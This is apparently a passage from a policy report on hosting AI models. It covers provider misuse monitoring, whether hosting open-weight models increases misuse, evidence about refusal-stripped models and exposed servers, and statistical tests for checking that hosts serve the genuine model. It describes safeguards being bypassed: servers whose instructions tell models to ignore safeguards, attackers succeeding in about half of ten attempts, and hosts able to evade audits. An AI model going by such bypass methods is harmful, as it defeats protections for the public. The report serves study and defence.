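OpenAI has a similar policy on its own service, with more exceptions. By default, it keeps logs for abuse monitoring for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have their content left out. OpenAI can withdraw this exemption from a customer, with written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse regardless of the customer's agreement.

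Both companies have designed ways to search for patterns without reading customers' data. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the logs can stay in the customer's cloud account, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of serious misuse and sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers, including large American banks, and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

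OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a comparable system, Private Safety Processing. The customer gets the full alert, and OpenAI gets only its category and severity. OpenAI can then restrict the account, and a customer who disagrees can share the conversations and appeal.

Anthropic's design works well if an outsider has stolen a customer's keys, because the customer wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer is responsible for the misuse, because the customer also investigates the alert. OpenAI learns of such a case directly but has to judge it without seeing the evidence, so it may cut off a company doing legitimate security research. Neither company has published how much misuse its system catches.

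Anthropic is temporarily letting eligible customers use Fable without stored logs, an exception that AWS says will end on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. Until then, Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check these customers' requests, but nobody can review the past month's requests. Customers who don't want their logs stored after the exception ends can move to an open-weight model on Bedrock, where AWS keeps no prompts for review, or run one themselves. Strict monitoring of the strongest proprietary models may therefore push some confidential work towards models that hosts monitor less closely or that no outsider monitors.

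## Does hosting an open-weight model raise or lower the risk of misuse?

A company that hosts an open-weight model makes it available to people who couldn't run it themselves, and some of them will misuse it. The host may also attract people who would otherwise have misused the model on their own machines, where nobody could stop them. Whether misuse rises or falls overall depends on the size of each group and on how much misuse the host prevents. Nobody appears to have measured any of these directly, but several studies provide indirect evidence.

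### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define the marginal risk of open models as how much they increase deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. For example, if a model only repeats what Wikipedia says about a virus, its marginal risk is low, even if the answer looks alarming.

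They divide an assessment into six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much risk exists without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. Those six couldn't show on their own that open models had made society less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong.

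Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two threats themselves. They thought the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use the same models. They thought it was considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and had already done so. The judgement about software flaws, made in February 2024, may no longer hold. They knew then of no attackers who had used an open model this way, and Kimi K3, whose hacking skills worried government testers, came out more than two years later.

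A host needs to assess misuse risk differently from a developer releasing a model. Before publishing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to consider everything people might do with the weights. The weights were already public when AWS listed the model, so the marginal risk of the listing was only the misuse that would not have happened without it.

That amount is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what AWS's customers would have done otherwise. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026 in warning that marginal-risk results can mislead for this reason.

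### How hosting could raise the risk

Hosting most obviously raises the risk of misuse by removing the need for hardware. Tse and colleagues divide possible offenders into ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and groups with resources comparable to a model developer's. The cost of hardware holds back all but the best-resourced of these, but a host that charges a cent or two per request largely removes that barrier, because an ordinary user can then send prompts to the same model as a professional team.

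A host can also answer thousands of requests at once, which is useful for crimes that depend on volume, such as phishing. Someone with one rented server would need much longer to generate the same number of messages.

Zhang describes offenders by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A host provides infrastructure and reduces the technical skill and money required, but it doesn't provide a laboratory or a team that can work in secret for a year. Hosting therefore probably adds more to the risk of fraud and hacking, where computing may be the main obstacle, than to the risk of biological weapons.

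A listing can also make a model look respectable. Application developers who wouldn't download weights from a stranger may pick the same model from a well-known company's catalogue, assuming somebody has checked it. If they put the model in a product without filters, the product's users can misuse it too.

Some hosts also offer fine-tuning, which lets customers change a model's behaviour without owning GPUs. Unlike someone who only publishes weights, these hosts can inspect the training data before fine-tuning begins. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) urge cloud companies and online training services to vet that data more strictly.

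Hugging Face's chief executive offered to keep the hate-speech model GPT-4chan online without its one-click features. According to Gorwa and Veale, the aim was to make the model harder to use for people with less technical skill. The change would have made very little difference to anyone who could already run it.

A host can also sell models that others have altered so that they rarely refuse requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security research company 10a Labs, describes Venice.ai, whose 144 models include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several altered models. Venice.ai commissioned one of the altered models and reports that it refuses 2.2% of requests. 10a Labs found 77 projects on GitHub that use this model or Venice.ai's service, including at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

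### How hosting could lower the risk

Misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026. This is clearly true of a model on a private computer but much less true of one on Bedrock, because a host usually has payment records, may have logs, and can filter answers or suspend the customer.

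Hosting can only reduce misuse this way if some offenders switch to the host. They have reason to, because hosted models are convenient and often better than anything they could run at home. The people whom Microsoft sued in 2024 used stolen keys to access DALL-E, even though open image models that ran on a laptop were available. That was one group, but it shows that some offenders will accept monitoring to use a better model.

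A mainstream host could also draw customers away from a laxer one by charging less or responding faster. Among people who intend misuse, it would probably attract the least determined, because those who chose the laxer host for its lack of safeguards have a good reason to stay.

### A simple model

The model below is an original illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Suppose that a host lists an open-weight model, and over the following month:

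- *a* is the number of misuse attempts that happen only because of the listing
- *s* is the number of attempts that move to the host from places where nobody monitors them
- *d* is the share of attempts that the host stops

Without the listing, the *s* attempts would all have gone ahead and the *a* attempts would not have happened. With it, the host receives *a* + *s* attempts and lets through a share of 1 − *d*. The change in successful misuse is:

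(*a* + *s*)(1 − *d*) − *s* = *a*(1 − *d*) − *sd*

Hosting reduces misuse when this is negative, which means:

*d* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *s*)

If *a* is 40 and *s* is 60, the host has to stop more than 40% of the 100 attempts to reduce successful misuse. Stopping 60% cuts it from 60 attempts to 40, while stopping 20% raises it to 80.

The threshold depends heavily on how hard the model is to run:

| Model | *a* | *s* | Share the host must stop | Change if the host stops half |
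|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small enough for a laptop | 5 | 15 | More than 25% | 5 fewer |
| Needs one or two good GPUs | 40 | 60 | More than 40% | 10 fewer |
| Needs a large server or a cluster | 90 | 10 | More than 90% | 40 more |

Listing the smallest model has little effect on misuse. Most offenders can run it on their own machines, so the listing creates few new attempts and probably draws few existing ones to the host. Hardly anyone could run the largest model before it was listed, so nearly all the misuse on the host is new, and the host has to stop almost all of it to keep total misuse from rising.

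Open-weight models vary widely in size. *Beyond the Binary* noted in July 2025 that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times larger than others. A policy that suits models at one end of that range could easily be wrong for those at the other.

The thresholds also assume that no other host offers the model. By October 2026 at least 26 companies sold access to Kimi K3, so a new host would create few opportunities that didn't already exist. Many of its offenders would come from other hosts, which stop some misuse themselves. If those hosts stop a share *e*, the new one reduces misuse when:

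*d* > (*a* + *se*) ÷ (*a* + *s*)

With *a* at 10, *s* at 90 and *e* at 30%, the threshold is 37%. A host that arrives late therefore only needs to be somewhat stricter than its competitors. Each new host adds little on its own, but together the hosts have opened Kimi K3 to nearly everyone who couldn't run it themselves. The bottom row of the table is the better guide to their combined effect.

### What the model leaves out

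In the model, a phishing email and an attack on a hospital each count as one attempt. A host could therefore prevent fifty scams, enable one serious attack and appear to have reduced misuse. Measuring harm instead of counting attempts would solve this in principle, but someone would have to estimate the harm. The model also omits the good that legitimate customers do with a hosted AI model, which could justify some extra risk.

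Some offenders will go elsewhere when a host stops them. Suppose that half of those who had moved to the host go back to their own machines and succeed there. In the example with 40 new attempts and 60 that moved, the threshold rises from 40% to 57%, because the host now prevents only half as much of the existing misuse:

40 ÷ (40 + 60 × 0.5) ≈ 0.57

If all of them go back, the host can at best break even, and only by stopping every new attempt.

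Going back would be easy for small models. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models altered to remove refusals and found 3,471, published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also found 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly in formats that suit home computers. Hugging Face later removed one account that had made 936 of the copies, but 10a Labs says copies remain elsewhere. Lin and colleagues, who used a broader definition, found that 33% of the 11,598 models they identified were also on at least one of five other hubs.

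Repeat offenders complicate the value of *d*. Suspending an account can prevent attempts that the offender hasn't made yet, so *d* may understate what a host achieves. But offenders can also keep trying. The International AI Safety Report (2025), in an update published that November, says that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%:

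1 − 0.93<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.52

A host with safeguards like these could report stopping 93% of attempts even though about half of determined attackers eventually succeed. If one success is enough to do the harm, *d* should be the share of people stopped, not the share of prompts. The tests concerned safeguards in general, so a host that suspended attackers after their second or third attempt would stop more of them.

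### How much misuse happens on self-hosted models?

Most of the evidence about self-hosting concerns Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from that machine, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. Researchers can then find it, and strangers can use it for free while the owner pays for the electricity.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports a search for such servers, conducted with Censys, a company that scans the internet. The search found 175,108 servers in 130 countries over 293 days. Of these, 36% appeared in only one observation, while about 23,000 persistent servers accounted for most of the activity. The most common models had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and smaller ones were almost as common.

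The researchers found at least 201 servers whose standard instructions told the model to ignore its safeguards. Carrier Management (2026), a trade publication for insurers, reported that the same researchers could read the instructions for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, and judged that 7.5% of those could enable harm. That is just under 2% of all the models observed, though there could be more among the models whose instructions they couldn't see.

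These figures count the servers that someone could misuse, not the people who have misused them. A SentinelLABS director told reporters that some of the use was obviously criminal, but the published figures don't show how much. Censys' *Ollama Drama*, an account of an earlier search, mentions only anecdotal cases of misuse.

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four fake open servers to see what strangers would do with them. Two were in a commercial cloud and two on a university network. The servers ran for 84 days from the end of June 2026 and received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses. About 79% of the requests were only queries about which models or software the server had. Another 56,063 were for the model itself, and most of those contained trivial tests, such as simple sums or an instruction to repeat a word.

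Only 19 prompts, about one in 3,000 requests for the model, asked for something plainly harmful, such as a recipe for an illegal drug. Visitors more often attacked the server, for example by trying to steal passwords or install software that mines cryptocurrency.

Misuse of open servers may be more common than these results suggest, because the fake servers had no real model behind them. Two of the four gave the same fixed reply to every prompt, and the other two could do little more than basic arithmetic and repetition. An offender who tested the server first would have realised that something was wrong and left. The servers also received 501 requests to download altered models, which suggests that some visitors had further plans. This kind of study also misses people who misuse models on private machines, since they have no reason to look for a stranger's server.

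Self-hosting and cloud hosting also overlap. SentinelLABS found that 32% of the exposed servers ran on the largest cloud companies' machines, where customers had rented computers and installed the models themselves. The cloud company could switch off such a computer, but it wouldn't normally see the prompts. It would be more likely to notice misuse if the customer switched to its model catalogue.

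This evidence is mainly about small models. It gives some idea of how many offenders might move to a host in the top two rows of the table, but provides almost no information about models the size of Kimi K3.

### Does easier access lead to more misuse?

10a Labs found some evidence that making altered models easier to install increases their use. It counted 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend these models. Developers published about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025, by which time Ollama's library let people install many altered models with one command. The supply of altered models grew fastest only after November 2025, when a new tool made them easier to produce. So the number of applications seems to have followed ease of use more than the number of models available.

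Part of the growth reflects the popularity of AI. The number of open generative AI projects roughly doubled in 2024, according to GitHub figures cited in *Beyond the Binary*. Applications built on altered models seem to have grown considerably faster, by a factor of about five or six in a year and a half. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is the total number of projects and the second is the number of new applications each month.

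It is also unclear how many of these applications are harmful. 10a Labs classed 25% as explicitly malicious, but it used an AI model to sort them and did not check the results against human judgements. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals review the projects they found, and judged 14 of 229 applications (about 6%) to have malicious purposes. The two teams used different definitions and studied different periods, so the true share could be near either figure. Neither team measured how often people used the applications to cause harm.

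Hosting seems to matter even when a model is easy to run. Muah.AI, an erotic role-play service that Lin and colleagues studied, had more than 14,000 active users, according to its own discussion forum. Two of the models behind it were altered models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which would run on a good home computer. Yet at least 183 people said they had paid for membership, at $19.99 to $99.99 a month. Many people would not regard erotic role-play between adults as misuse, but there have been reports of prompts on the service that involved child sexual abuse. If offenders value convenience as much as these customers did, a listing could lead to more new misuse of small models than the five attempts in the table.

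For very large models, the evidence is only indirect. The government tests of Kimi K3 show that it could help with serious attacks, and few people have the hardware to run it without a host. This makes a high value of *a* plausible, but it doesn't show how many of the new users have bad intentions. AWS listed Kimi K3 late, which might have allowed a comparison of misuse before and after, but other hosts already offered the model, so even good figures from AWS would show only the effect of adding one more host.

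### Which models do offenders use?

Offenders use both open-weight and proprietary models. SentinelLABS notes that developers of the leading proprietary models have reported criminals and state-backed groups using their services for spam, phishing, disinformation and breaking into networks. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* says that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence and to make fake images of child sexual abuse.

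These reports can't show which kind of model offenders prefer, because OpenAI and Anthropic can search their own records for misuse, but nobody keeps comparable records for models run on private machines. A tally of known cases would therefore make proprietary models look worse than they are.

Lin and colleagues tried to get round this by looking at what offenders sell to one another. They found 32 listings that involved altered or unprotected open models, out of 16,106 from three underground forums. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other twelve experienced users explained how to build one. The small number may mean that these models weren't very popular with criminals, or that people who can download a model for free have little reason to buy one.

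They also identified 52 websites that ran such models for the public. About 71% of the sites also offered models with safeguards, including proprietary ones such as GPT-4o. The sites' operators seem to choose models much as other businesses do, by matching each one to a task.

### How much misuse do hosts stop?

No major host has published a figure that could be used for *d*. The closest is Amazon's "up to 88%" for its Guardrails filters, but a customer who intends to misuse the model can leave them off.

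Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed service is safe just because its operator could monitor it, and the same caution applies to hosts of open-weight models. A host that advertises that a model will answer anything is unlikely to stop much misuse. If *d* is zero, the change in misuse equals *a*, so hosting can't reduce misuse.

The share of misuse that a careful host can stop also depends on the type of misuse. A request for sexual images of a child is easy to classify, but a request to find flaws in software could come from the company that wrote it or from someone planning to attack it, and the wording may be identical. Kapoor and colleagues make this point about proprietary models, but it applies equally to open-weight ones. A host could block all requests to find software flaws, but that would turn away the defenders who benefit most from the model.

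This is a particular problem for Kimi K3, because hacking is the misuse that most concerned government testers. So few people could run the model themselves that hosts would probably have to stop something like 90% of attempted misuse for hosting to have reduced misuse overall. On Bedrock, that would fall mainly to AWS's automated abuse detection, which is unlikely to stop that much because many attempts look like ordinary security work. Hosting has therefore probably increased misuse of the largest open-weight models, though nobody knows by how much. For models that run on a laptop, hosting could raise or lower misuse, and the effect is probably small.

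## Is a hosted open-weight model the same from one provider to the next?

Hosts that offer the same open-weight model can give answers of very different quality. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven hosts of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on the same maths problems. The best host got 75% right and the worst 40%. On a simple classification task, all nine hosts tested scored 100%. These tests were small, but in larger ones, with 100 or 150 questions each, one host of this model also did about as well as the others on general knowledge and far worse on multi-step problems.

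In tests by He and colleagues, more expensive hosts were consistently faster, but price had almost no correlation with accuracy. The researchers can't say what caused the differences, partly because all their requests went through one router from one location.

### What one model name covers

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, argue that customers of a host are buying a service, and that the model's name describes only part of it. They define a service by eight things, *S* = (*v*, *p*, *π*, *W*, *C*, *L*, *R*, *t*):

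- *v* is the model variant, such as the original release or a later update
- *p* is the provider, meaning the host
- *π* is the protocol, the format of requests and replies
- *W* is the context, or how much text the service can handle at once
- *C* is the price
- *L* is the speed, including the wait before an answer starts
- *R* is reliability, including whether an application can recover from errors
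- *t* is the time of measurement

Some of these differences can make a service unusable for a particular job. A host that accepts only 32,000 tokens is no use to a law firm whose contracts run to 100,000, however cheap it is. Li and colleagues also found that some hosts reported success and returned an empty reply when a request had failed. An application can't easily distinguish this from a successful request in which the model generated no text.

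Hosts can also run the same weights differently. For example, a host can quantize them, rounding each weight from 16 bits to 8 or 4. At 4 bits, Qwen3-32B needs 16 GB of memory instead of 64, so it fits on a cheaper chip. Rounding slightly changes the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, which can make its answers worse. Even among hosts that advertised the same precision, He and colleagues found large differences in accuracy.

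Hosts can also use different prompt templates. A template adds markers that show the model who is speaking, and often some standing instructions. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that two hosts, Cerebras and DeepInfra, used an older template for Llama 3.1 8B. A different template can change the model's answers even if the weights are identical, and so can a host's filters.

Some differences are mistakes. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's own service that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the model from choosing the most likely token. Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. They also cite Moonshot's tests of companies hosting Kimi K2. On measures of how the model called outside tools, some hosts' versions were only a 61–72% match for Moonshot's reference version.

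People who run models themselves are not immune. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examines quantized files on public model hubs that don't work at all.

### How an outsider can test for sameness

A tester can't just ask two services the same question and check that the answers match. Models usually choose tokens partly at random. Even with the randomness turned off, adding numbers in a different order can change how they are rounded, and that tiny difference may change which token the model chooses. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs with the randomness off.

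Testers therefore ask whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of possible answers in the same proportions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to do this:

1. Choose some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. Run the published weights on a trusted machine and collect about ten answers to each prompt.
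3. Send the same prompts to the host, with the same settings, and collect as many answers.
4. Measure the gap between the two sets.
5. Calculate how often a gap that large would arise by chance if both sets came from the same model.

They measure the gap with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It is large when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. For one prompt:

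MMD = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are two answers from the published weights, *y* and *y*′ are two answers from the host, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are, and Gao and colleagues got good results with one that counts the positions where both answers have the same character.

Suppose the prompt asks for an animal with a three-letter name. The model with the published weights returns "cat" half the time and "cow" half the time, while the host's version returns "cat" 90% of the time. Two identical answers match in all three letter positions, while "cat" and "cow" match only in the first.

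- Two answers from the weights are identical half the time, so their average similarity is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.
- Two answers from the host are identical 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so theirs is 0.82 × 3 + 0.18 × 1 = 2.64.
- One answer from each source is identical half the time, which gives 2 again.

The MMD is 2 + 2.64 − 2 × 2 = 0.64. If the host also answered "cat" half the time, the MMD would be 2 + 2 − 2 × 2 = 0.

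Real samples are small, so the MMD is rarely zero even for identical models. To allow for this, the tester can mix all the answers, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating this many times. If only one shuffle in a hundred produces an MMD as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't show what the host changed, whether it did so on purpose or whether the answers are any worse.

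### What the tests found in live services

Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies in the summer of 2024, covering four Llama models. They counted a service as different only if its answers didn't fit the published weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Eleven services failed this test, including all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's four. Microsoft Azure, DeepInfra and Together AI passed for every model tested. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model.

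Liang co-founded Together AI, though the researchers say they shared nothing with any of the companies before publication. The results are also more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about these hosts today.

A dishonest host could cheat on this test by spotting customers who send the same prompt ten times, then sending their requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to a cheaper one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the host only once. They generate 100 answers to each prompt from the published weights, score every answer by how unusual its tokens are, and see where the host's answer ranks. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks over 100 prompts should be spread evenly. Bunching suggests a different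 model.

This test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at two hosts, Nebius and Novita, but not Gemma 2 9B at Nebius, so a host may match the published weights for one model and not for another. It also avoided a false alarm from the MMD test, which had flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the difference largely disappeared. In laboratory trials, their test was good at detecting hidden instructions for a model to ignore its safeguards, but it couldn't reliably detect 8-bit versions.

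Karvonen and colleagues' method is more sensitive. A computer's "random" choices depend on a starting number called a seed. If the host and the tester use the same seed and the same procedure for choosing tokens, their models should make nearly identical choices. The tester runs the host's answer through a trusted copy of the model and measures how far each token falls short of the one the copy would have chosen. In laboratory tests, this method detected 4-bit versions within about 300 tokens.

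A November 2025 test of five live services hosting Llama 3.1 8B used 2,000 prompts with the randomness turned off, which removed the need for a shared seed. Groq's results were close to those of the 16-bit model, and SiliconFlow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, probably in part because Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template. A host could still cheat by using the genuine model only for requests with the randomness turned off.

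All these methods require the tester to run the model, which is expensive for one as large as Kimi K3. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Ventor-QTest*, use the developer's own service as the reference instead. They asked DeepSeek V4 Flash to choose between digits, using 12 prompts and repeating each one 50 times, at a cost of about a third of a cent per host. All six outside hosts differed from DeepSeek's service. The researchers also gave each version 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model can work through a computer's command line:

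| Host | Average gap from DeepSeek's service | Terminal-Bench tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, tested against itself | About 0 | 54% |
| DeepInfra | 0.12 | 52% |
| DigitalOcean | 0.13 | 37% |
| Volcengine Ark | 0.16 | 60% |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.19 | 43% |
| StreamLake | 0.30 | 58% |
| Aliyun | 0.57 | 51% |

The size of the gap was almost unrelated to how well a host did. Aliyun had by far the largest gap but passed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek. DigitalOcean did worst, and in a separate test it had the largest occasional deviations. However, most of its failures were timeouts, so slow service may be the cause. On a set of hard science questions, all seven versions scored between 70% and 75%.

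Wu and colleagues work in a laboratory at Tencent, whose cloud business competes with some of these hosts. Their method also can't show whether DeepSeek's own service matches the weights DeepSeek published.

A test that all six hosts fail may be too strict to be much use to customers. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for a range of legitimate settings and looks for answers that would be unusual under all of them. The researchers tried it on 26 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B through OpenRouter. They treated these services as honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each. In 13 of 16 trials where another model secretly wrote a tenth of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting the substitution. The test would suit the homework company, which uses Gemma 4 31B through OpenRouter and cares more about a substituted model than a rounding difference.

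Detecting an altered model can depend on the choice of prompt. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), one kind of prompt revealed a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model, but another did not.

### Choosing a host automatically

Routers can exploit the differences between hosts. Li and colleagues studied requests sent through AI Ping, a Chinese routing service, in the last three months of 2025. About 1.5 million requests for Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan, 37.8% less than the 7,355 yuan they would have cost at the official price. In a sample of about a million requests for DeepSeek V3.2, routing raised average output speed by about 90% compared with the official service.

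These figures don't show that customers got equally good answers. Li and colleagues matched services by model name and did not check that each host ran the same weights at the same precision, so some of the saving may have come from inferior versions. The sample covers one company's customers, about 89% of the requests came from within China, and the company has not published the request logs. Several of the researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which gains if customers believe routing is worthwhile, and they disclose this conflict of interest.

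He and colleagues provide better evidence because they measured accuracy first. They picked the cheapest host that was within five percentage points of the most accurate one and available more than 90% of the time. This saved a median of 50% compared with the most expensive host.

These choices go out of date. When He and colleagues repeated their measurements 13 days later, the best choice had changed in 4 of 17 cases, and over the next 30 days it changed in 2 of 18. Prices had hardly moved. The best choice usually changed because a host had recovered from an outage, limited its traffic or stopped offering the model, but sometimes because a host's answers had become worse. OpenRouter's default ranking doesn't measure accuracy, so it wouldn't show that a host had become worse at maths.

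### What a safety test covers

Safety test results for an open-weight model may not apply when the model is run in a different setup. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before releasing it, but a host may round the weights, use a different template or add its own instructions. Results from a hosted service may also not apply to the weights alone. If the host's filter blocks a request for help making a nerve agent, a tester may think the model refused, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter.

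Researchers who use hosted models for convenience can blur the distinction between a model's published weights and a provider's service. *When Refusals Fail* (2025), a study of how AI agents handle harmful tasks, accessed DeepSeek V3.1 through OpenRouter. Its results describe the services that OpenRouter used at the time, which may not have behaved exactly like the published weights.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how often the same open-weight model refuses harmful requests at different hosts. *RefusalBench* (2026) found far more refusals of biology prompts through Anthropic's service than through other companies' services, and linked the refusals more to the service than to the weights. But it compared different models, so it can't show how much changing the host affects refusals.

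Some laboratory evidence suggests that the way a host runs a model could affect safety. Models like Kimi K3 use only a few of their experts for each token, and a host can save computing by using even fewer. *SafeStart* (2026) examines this shortcut. When the researchers cut the number of experts from eight to two, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.3% to 31.6%, according to one automatic classifier. That probably exaggerates the danger, because nearly half of the newly harmful answers were degenerate text and a second classifier found a rise of only 1.5 percentage points. Cutting the number to four made little difference. The experiment doesn't show that any commercial host takes this shortcut.

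A proper comparison of hosts would have to repeat each prompt many times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four fairly small models and found that, depending on the model, between 6.7% and 12.0% of harmful prompts got highly inconsistent responses when only the seed or the amount of randomness changed. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 80% of the time. If a tester asks two identical hosts once each, they will disagree 32% of the time:

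2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

A tester who asked only once could easily conclude that one host was less safe than the other.

### Why customers can't check a proprietary model this way

Customers of a proprietary model have no published weights to compare it with, but they can compare one seller with another. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses the developer's official service as the reference for most models. It uses self-hosted copies only for gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron, both open-weight models. A bank could similarly compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude from Anthropic, or this month's answers with last month's. Neither comparison would show whether Anthropic's service runs the same model that Anthropic tested for safety.

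A proprietary name can also cover more than one model. When Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to *Permission Denied* (2026). The researchers left this fallback on when they tested Fable 5, so their scores describe the combination that customers use.

Anthropic can check its own service with methods such as that of Karvonen and colleagues, and it can set conditions for the companies that host its models. Moonshot has less control over Kimi's other hosts, but it publishes the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of tests that covers tool calls, images, long reasoning and coding. Customers who doubt a host's version of Kimi can also compare it with the published weights. Claude's weights aren't published, so customers who doubt it have to rely on Anthropic.

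## How do developers choose between open-weight and proprietary models?

Most companies that build products on AI models use at least some open-weight ones, and many use both kinds. In this section, "developers" means these application developers, not the organisations that train models. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research company SlashData, 79% of developers used open models (those with downloadable weights) and 71% used closed ones. Half used both, 29% used only open models and 21% used only closed ones. These last three figures total 100%, so the survey results seem to exclude developers who use no AI models.

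Developers used open models for slightly more purposes than closed ones, 5.1 on average against 4.6, but got them into production less often. IT之家's *Mozilla发布2026开源AI报告* (2026), a news report on the survey, reports that 51% of teams with open models reached production, against 63% of teams with closed ones. Mozilla broke the rates down by company size for 954 professional developers and attributed the gap to a lack of tools, not of money. Another possible explanation is that free weights encourage people to start more experiments that they never meant to finish.

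The survey also asked what makes open models difficult to use. Of 1,411 developers, 27% named the cost of infrastructure or computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance, 23% the complexity of deployment and 22% a lack of specialised support. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Computing, maintenance and deployment are mostly problems for developers who run the weights themselves, and a cloud catalogue takes over much of that work. Developers who had given up open models mentioned cost and compliance about as often as those who still used them, but mentioned operational problems more often.

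### What developers use most

The survey counted developers, but routers count tokens, so a few heavy users can dominate a router's figures. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a router called AI Gateway. Open-weight models processed 7% of its tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026). In October, heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% for the first time.

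The change in spending was much smaller. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open-weight models took only 14% of estimated spending in August, and calculates that a closed token cost about 7.8 times as much as an open one:

(86 ÷ 44) ÷ (14 ÷ 56) ≈ 7.8

In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of tokens on Vercel's gateway but under 4% of spending, according to the company's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Customers therefore spent roughly ten times as much or more per token on proprietary models that month. They may since have moved to more expensive open-weight models. Only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production in June, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

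OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models processed 31% of the platform's tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026, while closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

Much of the growth in tokens came from agents, which are programs that use a model to work through a task in many steps. An agent usually resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model at every step. In October the average request from an agent on OpenRouter had 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request that seemed to come from a person. By November agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests. A company that gives an open-weight model one long, repetitive job can therefore count for more in the rankings than a company that asks a proprietary model hundreds of short questions.

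OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* counts only tokens that pass through OpenRouter's own interface. It leaves out a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic and a hospital that runs open weights on its own machines, so it undercounts the use of both proprietary and open-weight models. Router users are also probably more willing than others to change models. At Databricks, a data company whose gateway serves thousands of enterprises, the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Millward's *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (2026). Open-weight models are gaining on all three platforms, but no single platform's data gives a reliable market share.

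### How far behind are open-weight models?

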